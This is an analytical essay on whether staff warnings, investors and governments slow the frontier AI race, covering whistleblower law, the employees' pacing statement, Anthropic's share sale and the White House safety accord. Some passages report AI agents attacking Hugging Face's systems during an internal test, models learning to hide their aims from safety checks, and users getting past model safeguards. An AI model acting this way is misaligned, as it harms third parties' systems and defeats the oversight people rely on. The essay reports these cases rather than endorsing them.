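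Häggström objects on moral grounds that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. He compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After Amodei's first essay he thought Anthropic was offering to slow to 50, but after the second he revised this to 85. Amodei had already argued that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed it could be done safely.

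They disagree mostly about the size of the danger and about what rivals would do, and no framework can settle either question. But the record shows that rival companies have so far copied rules, tests and filters, which are a relatively small burden and impress recruits. There is less sign that they copy precautions that slow them down. Anthropic did not match OpenAI's August pause, and by December 5 its own waiting period was only five days old, too recent for anyone to have copied it.

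Escape clauses may spread in the same way. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted one six months later, though OpenAI may have thought of it independently. Anthropic has since added a limited version of the race to the top to its policy. If a competitor finds a significantly better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a serious effort to match it, provided that doing so costs no more than it cost the competitor. It also says it "will not necessarily delay" its own models in the meantime.

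## Do warnings from engineers and researchers change what their employers do?

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about it, but staff who see a danger don't always have that much influence. They can stay and object, go public, leave, or carry on with their work. Many do more than one of these, such as objecting for a while and then leaving.

### What weighs on the choice

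AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which employees usually earn by staying for a set period. The shares gain value as the company grows, so an employee whose warning slowed the company down would lose money even if nobody retaliated.

The shares can also come with conditions. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). This is one of the clearest cases of an employee's protest changing a frontier developer's policy. The concession was small, though, because OpenAI only gave up a way of silencing people and didn't have to delay a model.

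In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

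Staying and objecting has risks too. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her opposing a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this uncertainty alone may signal to remaining employees that objecting is risky.

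Many people also stay because they think leaving could make things worse, by letting a rival get ahead or a less careful person take over the job. Anthropic gave the first of these reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The strength of the argument depends partly on the job. A safety researcher's resignation may make the company less cautious without slowing it down. If someone who makes models more capable resigns, the company slows somewhat, but the race as a whole slows only if that person doesn't join a competitor.

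Employees who leave may even start a competitor. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, and it now competes with OpenAI for the lead. They may have made the industry more careful, as Amodei believes, but in models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an extra competitor can make a race more dangerous.

### What the law protects

Staff who report a danger have some legal protection, but it depends on where they work, what they do and whom they tell.

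| | California's SB 53 | EU law | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and former staff | AI company employees; a later version adds contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic dangers, or breaches of SB 53 itself | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or lawbreaking |
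| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force; covers the AI Act since August 2026 | Not law |

Under SB 53, a danger is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is a high threshold for an early warning. An OpenAI engineer who had foreseen the attack on Hugging Face might not have met it, since the attack injured nobody. In late amendments, legislators also narrowed the group of people who qualify for protection and weakened the safeguards, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

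EU law protects people who report lawbreaking, but not those who report only a danger. However, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most powerful models, so ignoring such a risk can itself break the law. If an employer punishes someone who has reported a breach, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. Most frontier developers do most of their work in the United States, so these rules probably cover only a minority of the people who would need them.

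The federal bill would fill much of this gap. It would protect an employee who reasonably believed a model was dangerous, even if the company had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions. All three were still proposals in August, and Congress was working on the defence bill in early December.

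### When nearly everyone threatens to leave

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power they could have. The board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

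The employees had several reasons to side with Altman. Many of them trusted him, and the board never gave them a detailed explanation for dismissing him. They also stood to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal might have collapsed along with the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but signed the employees' letter.

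OpenAI's staff had the leverage to bring back a chief executive because nearly all of them threatened to leave. A company can replace one researcher, but it can't replace almost its whole staff at once, especially if another company with plenty of computing power has offered to hire them. The episode is weaker evidence that staff chose money over safety, since a law firm's review later found that the board had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's staff have not made a comparable threat to slow that pace.

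An employee considering such a threat faces a coordination problem much like the one between companies. Someone who walks out alone gives up a salary and shares but barely slows the work. If most colleagues walk out too, the company has to listen. So it matters a lot whether employees know how many others share their fears.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says that society may need to buy time, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The employees ask the US government to support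 an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

More than 1,200 people had signed the statement by the next day. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, Amodei, and several of his co-founders. The number had passed 1,300 by August 4, when New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026).

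The signatories asked nothing of their own employers in the statement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". Wildeford says they want the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, went a little further in a comment beside his signature, where he said he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

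Management at Anthropic and OpenAI had little reason to object to the statement. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies officially endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On June 4, almost eight weeks before the statement, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7 Los Angeles.

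So this was closer to a joint request from staff and management than to workers confronting their bosses. They asked the government to solve a problem that neither group could solve alone, which fits the coordination game. Like the executives' endorsements of pacing in September, the signatures show little about what anyone would give up.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, with the first 1,134 signatures. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. OpenAI's total was less than half the number who had signed the letter supporting Altman in 2023, even though the company had grown a great deal since then. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. Some may just have wanted to avoid attention, but it is striking that so many withheld their names from a statement their employers mostly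 supported.

The 70 comments on that list show how much the signatories disagreed. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Another OpenAI employee insisted that the United States keep its lead. Very few criticised their own company, but Swante Scholz of Google worried that his employer was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely.

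The statement may be most useful for letting the signatories see one another. Jeff Klingner, also of Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies, in China as well as the United States, know that the others want to slow down too. The list starts to provide that knowledge, but almost all of the first-day signatures came from four American companies.

An earlier letter in 2026 attracted fewer signatures than the July statement but asked for much more. In "We Will Not Be Divided", hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on AI use. The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that Google and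 OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. The employees were therefore asking their companies to make a real sacrifice by passing up a customer.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee. On September 8, he announced on X that he was leaving the company and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

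According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), the researcher argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not claim it was fake. In his account, researchers see the danger clearly but carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision on their own.

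Coxon, who knew Anthropic well, told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he predicted that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI or China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares, so he could say that he had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value. He still owned OpenAI shares, but his posts attacked OpenAI as well. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly left after years of work, and Mills presumes they kept their shares. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but he could still be wrong about how likely a catastrophe is.

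Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Although the two men agreed about the danger, Hubinger kept his job. Their opposite choices may partly reflect their work, since Coxon had been making models more capable while Hubinger was trying to make them safe.

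By the next evening, Coxon's main post had over 115 million views, though not necessarily from that many people. Few warnings about AI can have spread so far so quickly. Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Republican leaders gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent, and the House planned to sit for only four more days before the November election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

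SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon if he had stayed at Anthropic and posted the same thing. The law covers only employees with certain safety duties, which pretraining researchers don't usually have, and it protects reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, not posts on social media.

### How much credit do the warnings deserve?

Amodei's call to slow down may not have been prompted by Coxon's resignation, although he published it four days later and *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the two events one after the other. Amodei says he was convinced because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

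Earlier events support his account. Altman said in July that the industry might have to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a similar argument two days before Coxon resigned. Amodei's plan included a commitment to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, which would have been hard to work out from scratch in four days. Staff and executives had seen the same evidence over the summer and probably drew similar conclusions from it.

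Coxon could still have affected the timing of the essay. An executive already planning such an essay would have had good reason to publish it in the week when people were asking whether his company was gambling with their lives. Amodei also had little reason to credit somebody who had just accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. The employees' statement is more likely to have had some influence, since Amodei links to it when he describes his goal as "pacing the frontier". But he had signed it himself, so it is very unlikely to have changed his mind.

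Objections inside a company may matter more than public ones. OpenAI had set a standard for releasing models, so when its researchers questioned GPT-6.1 Astra, a failure to meet that standard gave management a reason to act. The company gave up a planned release as a result, which is more than any public letter has achieved. But the reported warning that OpenAI's training approach could lead to a hacking incident did not prevent one, and Boeing's engineers also warned about the 737 MAX without success.

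Nobody can say whether employers more often act on warnings or ignore them, because the public usually doesn't hear about it when a researcher persuades a manager to fix a problem. People whose objections fail are more likely to resign or talk to reporters.

Employees may also have some influence when they choose where to work. Amodei claims that recruits can get rival companies interested in a safety practice, which is plausible because companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. If he is right, cautious researchers can affect the industry without giving up their pay or breaking a confidentiality agreement.

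But the evidence for his claim is thin. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but he doesn't say how many gave this kind of reason, which practices they named or which companies responded. He also benefits if people believe that joining Anthropic makes its rivals safer. Other developers copied safety frameworks, but they also faced pressure from governments and the press, and they may have found the idea useful in itself. A better test would compare companies that lost recruits because they lacked a particular practice with companies that didn't, and see which adopted it sooner.

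## Do investors reward caution or punish it?

Frontier developers rely on investors to help pay for computing power, so investors could do a lot to encourage or discourage caution. But an investor can believe a warning completely and still want the company to carry on, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### A stake of 10 and a harm of 1,000

Suppose an investor puts 10 into a developer. If things go well, the investor gains 100. If the developer's model causes a disaster, other people lose 1,000 and the investor loses the original 10. The investor loses no more than that because of limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts. Victims can sue the company for everything it owns, but they can't normally claim its shareholders' houses or savings.

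If the chance of disaster is 20%, the investor gains 78 on average (80% of 100, minus 20% of 10), but the project loses 122 on average when everyone's losses are counted. The investor comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of disaster is below about 91%, but everyone combined comes out ahead only if the chance is below about 9%.

An investor who owns the whole market has more reason to worry. Many pension funds and index funds come close, since they hold small stakes in a great many companies. Suppose half of the 1,000 falls on other listed companies. A fund that owned all of them and the developer would want the project to stop once the chance of disaster passed about 16%. Real funds own only part of each company, but if they own the same percentage of each, their gains and losses shrink equally and the limit stays at about 16%.

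| Chance of disaster | Investor in the developer alone | Owner of the whole market | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.5 | 69.5 | 44.5 |
| 20% | 78 | -22 | -122 |
| 50% | 45 | -205 | -455 |

A fund that owns the whole market also has less reason to care who wins the race. Suppose a delay would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 10% but let a rival take a fifth of the prize. An investor who owns only the developer would oppose the delay, because it lowers the expected gain from 78 to 71. The fund also owns the rival, so it loses nothing when the rival takes part of the prize, and the delay turns its expected loss of 22 into a gain of 39.

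This can help only to a limited extent. Much of the harm in a disaster would be deaths and injuries, which a portfolio's value doesn't fully reflect. OpenAI isn't publicly traded yet, so an index fund can't hold its shares in the usual way. And a fund manager paid for beating other managers this year may not care much about the market as a whole.

Investors have the least financial reason to account for the biggest disasters. A company can't pay out more than it has, and insurers may not be able to cover the rest. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity. If everyone died, nobody would be left to sue or to pay. Investors may care a great deal about their own deaths, but those who sell shares because they expect human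 extinction make no usable profit from being right, so share prices are a poor guide to how many people fear it.

### Bills that assume fast growth

Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026). Frontier developers have to earn a profit on that money, which means staying ahead of competitors and of cheaper models that anyone can download. Some of the industry insiders Mills spoke to doubted that developers could do this safely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, said he didn't believe companies could safely scale AI up, but Akshay Krishnaswamy, the chief architect at the software company Palantir, thought people could work out how.

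Anthropic has already promised to spend much of this money. Estimates of its computing commitments range from $750 billion to $900 billion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, gives the higher figure, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months. The company's revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion, and at that rate $900 billion equals more than 13 years of revenue. The commitments only make sense if Anthropic keeps growing quickly.

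Some of the contracts also require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements, forcing it to repay debt early and endangering its access to computers. Customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. Suppliers and lenders may therefore place a more direct limit than shareholders do on how long Anthropic can slow down.

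A short delay wouldn't cause any of this. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it first sold shares to the public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and it raised almost $80 billion more for itself in the sale. The total is about three times the $70 billion due in the first year, and the company had only $6.2 billion of debt. It could also use the computers for safety research or for serving customers while it held back work on new capabilities. A pause of a year or more that stopped revenue growing would be much harder to survive without renegotiating the contracts.

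The share price also depends on future growth. In June, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify that valuation. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. PitchBook estimated the actual margin at about 44% and thought a margin below 35% would cut the company's fair value by 70% to 81%.

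Safeguards that use a lot of computing power could reduce that margin. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. If Anthropic added monitoring at that rate to everything it runs for customers, and computing were its only direct cost, its margin would fall from 44% to about 33%. This is close to a worst case, since OpenAI built its monitoring for training and tests rather than for all its customers' work. The estimate still shows why investors might accept a cheap safeguard and resist an expensive one, even if both worked.

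### OpenAI stays private

Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 in an interview with *Fortune* released on September 12, the day of the four leaders' statements. Berkowitz reports that Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and would be better off doing it in private.

His reason implies that public shareholders would make the work harder, because they would see results every quarter and could sell as soon as a delay hurt sales. A few days later, Altman wrote that safety cases and monitoring "have significant costs", but that pacing would be "well worth this cost" (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). That is easier to say while his company has no public share price that could fall.

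OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Its operating loss from April to June was nearly twice its revenue, which would be awkward to show new investors. Staying private also spares it from publishing a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to people buying its shares. OpenAI still has investors to satisfy, though, because its private backers want a return too. If safety was the main reason, OpenAI made a sacrifice by putting off raising money while its closest rival raised a record amount. That sacrifice may not last long, since Ortutay reports that OpenAI plans to go public next year.

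### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Its risk section is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that people inside Anthropic share this concern. According to Nolan, it also says that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, so the company may become less able to measure how well they are aligned.

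Anthropic also concedes in its prospectus that its business could work against safety. Its success depends largely on having the best models, and their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safeguards, Mills reports.

Mills calls the document "unusually candid", but Mowshowitz thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI companies need a second kind of prospectus to cover those. That gap is to be expected in a document written for shareholders. Companies also list every risk they can think of to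 keep investors from later complaining that they weren't told, which makes the length alone weak evidence of how worried Anthropic is.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but was able to charge $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It sold $81 billion of shares in the largest flotation on record. This doesn't prove that buyers dismissed the warnings. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In the example above, an investor who accepted the 25% figure would still expect to gain 72.5.

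Investors may even have seen some of the warnings as good news. Two weeks before the flotation, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers thought that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. This is evidence that the recursive self-improvement Amodei wants to slow may be getting closer. But as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A shareholder who believes in that plan would take METR's finding as a sign that it is working.

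### The share price on November 30

The statements of September 12 can't show how investors in the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, felt about a slowdown. Neither company was publicly traded, and the stock market was closed that day because it was a Saturday. Alphabet, which owns Google, and SpaceX were publicly traded, but both have large businesses besides AI, so changes in their share prices would have been hard to interpret.

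Anthropic's November 30 announcement of its 14-day waiting period and delayed pretraining run looks like a better test. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). They closed up 15.86%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026). That gain works out to more than $250 billion in market value.

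Many AI shares rose that day as the whole sector recovered from a bad month, so the gains are weak evidence that investors reward caution. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reports gains of 3.6% for an index of chip companies and almost 9% for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Alphabet rose 7.35% after an investment bank praised its latest model.

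Anthropic rose more than these companies did, but its price had been jumping around since the flotation.

| Date | Anthropic's shares |
|---|---|
| November 19 | Opened 34% above the $83 offer price |
| November 20 | Around $86, with most of the first-day gain gone |
| November 24 | Fell by as much as 13%, to about $76 |
| November 27 | Rose 10.98% |
| November 30 | Rose 15.86% |

The cause of the fall on November 24 was unclear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). To test whether an announcement moved a share price, economists usually first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using months of earlier prices, but Anthropic had less than two weeks of price history.

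Even if the announcement did raise the price, investors may have had reasons other than safety. They may have thought voluntary limits would prevent stricter laws or reassure business customers. Amodei also called in the essay for a legal waiting period that would bind Anthropic's rivals. And the AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that the delays involved little sacrifice.

The 16% rise in price makes it unlikely that investors strongly objected to the delay, but it followed a cheap precaution, so it can't show how they would react to an expensive one. The Straits Times suggests that investor pressure helps explain why Anthropic chose 14 days when Amodei recommends 60 to 90. That is plausible, but he proposed the longer wait as a law for every frontier developer, and a company has reason to choose a shorter one when it is acting alone.

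### What a public benefit corporation can do

Anthropic's directors have more legal freedom than most to make decisions that lower shareholders' returns. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run.

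Directors can therefore delay a profitable model for safety's sake and defend the decision as part of their job, but the legal form does little to force careless directors to change. They can release the model and argue that the benefits to humanity outweigh the risk, and the law doesn't say how much weight each interest should get. If the directors get the balance wrong, members of the public can't sue, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can.

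Control of the votes probably matters more. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

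Outside shareholders don't have enough votes to make Anthropic speed up or slow down. If a fund that owns shares across the whole market wanted a pause, it would need the founders' votes to reach a majority, even if every other outside investor supported it. Investors can still sell their shares. A lower share price makes it harder for Anthropic to raise more money and to attract staff who are paid partly in shares, and it makes the founders poorer.

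In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's legal form might put some investors off. If it did, plenty of others were still willing to buy, judging by the price they paid in November. Those buyers may have decided that a company with such large expenses would grow quickly whatever its charter allowed.

### Rates, rules and customers

Press accounts of why investors bought or sold AI shares in November barely mention the danger itself. Writing before the flotation, Ortutay lists worries about a volatile market, a possible AI bubble, the public's growing dislike of AI and a crackdown by the new Congress. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) attributes the month's swings to doubts about profits, high interest rates and the Democrats' victories in the November elections, which could bring tougher rules. These are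 reporters' summaries, and investors may have fears they don't tell reporters about.

On this evidence, investors respond to the danger mainly when it seems likely to change the law or drive customers away. A warning can therefore lower share prices by persuading voters to demand regulation, even if investors are no more afraid of AI than before. A break-in can do the same by making businesses unwilling to trust a company with their data. Losing control of a much more capable model would be far worse, but it would not reduce the company's sales until it happened.

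Customers can also punish caution. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over its limits on military use, and the prospectus warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead other customers to delay buying or go elsewhere, Nolan reports. A federal appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

This may be the best example so far of investors tolerating a costly limit. The dispute began in February, and investors still valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June and $1.5 trillion in November. But its revenue was growing by 45% a quarter even in what Mowshowitz considers a disappointing summer, and investors can overlook a lot in a company growing that fast.

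## Do governments act on warnings, or on fear of a rival?

A government can make every developer in its country slow down at once, which no company or investor can do. In the two-developer game, a law that bound both players would end the dilemma, because neither would have to trust the other. But a president who thinks another country will pull ahead faces much the same choice as a company that thinks a competitor will.

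The table lists the US government's main actions on frontier AI in 2026.

| When | Action | Binding? | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From February | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Yes | Anthropic |
| June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models | Yes | Anthropic and its customers |
| June to August | The White House sets up a review of new models before release | No | Companies that take part |
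| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | The companies, if they keep to it |
| November 19 | The government requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Yes | Chinese developers and their suppliers |

The binding measures either kept American technology from foreigners or penalised a company for restricting the government's use of its technology. The measures meant to make American developers more careful were voluntary. This may be partly because export law already lets officials decide who abroad may have advanced technology, while controlling how an American company trains its models would probably take a new act of Congress. President Trump has shown little interest in asking for one.

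### The secret review

Until the spring of 2026, the Trump administration mostly left AI companies alone, arguing that rules would slow them down in the race with China. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) attributes the president's executive order of June 2 to worries about how well the AI model Claude Mythos could find weaknesses in the computers of banks, governments and hospitals. Under the order, companies may let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before releasing them to the public.

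The Commerce Department went much further that same month, ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after users reportedly got past their safeguards. Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks. So the government can act quickly on a disputed warning even when the consequences are serious, although here they fell on Anthropic. The order was also aimed at foreigners, even though a model without its safeguards is just as useful to an American criminal.

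Officials finished the details of the voluntary review by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not disclose what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping some of it secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test. But if companies can't see whether their rivals are taking part, the review does little to help them trust one another. A company that submits a model may fall up to a month behind one that doesn't, unless it can submit the model while still preparing the release.

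A bigger weakness is that the review happens just before public release. That would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, which they did during an internal test. The review also wouldn't stop a company from using an unreleased model to build the next one.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan exempts lower-cost "open" models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Reviewing every small open model would waste effort, but a mistake with one is permanent because nobody can recall it from thousands of private machines, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in June. The best open models come from China and are some months behind the American leaders, so an ability that alarms officials in this year's American model may be free to download next year.

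### Trump's answer to the call for pacing

On September 13, the day after the four company leaders endorsed pacing, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that he accepted some need for regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't identify, and said they were raising things that wouldn't happen. He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*.

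Trump thinks that winning would itself help deal with the dangers. He may be partly right, because in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer that knows it is far ahead can take more precautions, and the same could hold for a country. But a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it gives up some of it to take precautions, and Trump was arguing for keeping all of it. Being ahead of China also wouldn't protect the United States if agents escaped from an American company and did serious damage.

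### The White House accord

Sixteen days later, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with the industry. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives who signed: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

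1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should make sure its models don't get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that people fix the problems they find.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls work.
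4. An independent committee of the board hears from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they report.

These layers fit what went wrong at OpenAI quite well. A team doing the second layer's job might have connected the early signs that separate groups of staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face. The accord also covers training, which the pre-release review would not cover. Five rival developers promised outside checks as part of the accord. Two of them, Meta and SpaceXAI, have published much less about their safety practices than OpenAI and Anthropic have.

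But the four layers include no limit on speed and no penalty for a company that ignores its auditors. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Self-policing looks less reliable in light of a *New York Times* report from the same day, also cited by Basu, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking other systems.

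The president did ask Congress that day for an AI law that would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change he had just ordered federal agencies to make. He and the executives also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, and he plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On the scale from acknowledging a warning to stopping work, the accord is a promise to add safeguards. Anyone judging whether the companies keep that promise will depend heavily on auditors the companies let in.

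### Congress and the states

Congress has passed no law that limits how fast companies develop AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence would go furthest, but Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency even after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September. The whistleblower protections that Senators Grassley and Coons want to attach to the annual defence bill have more support from both parties and would burden companies much less.

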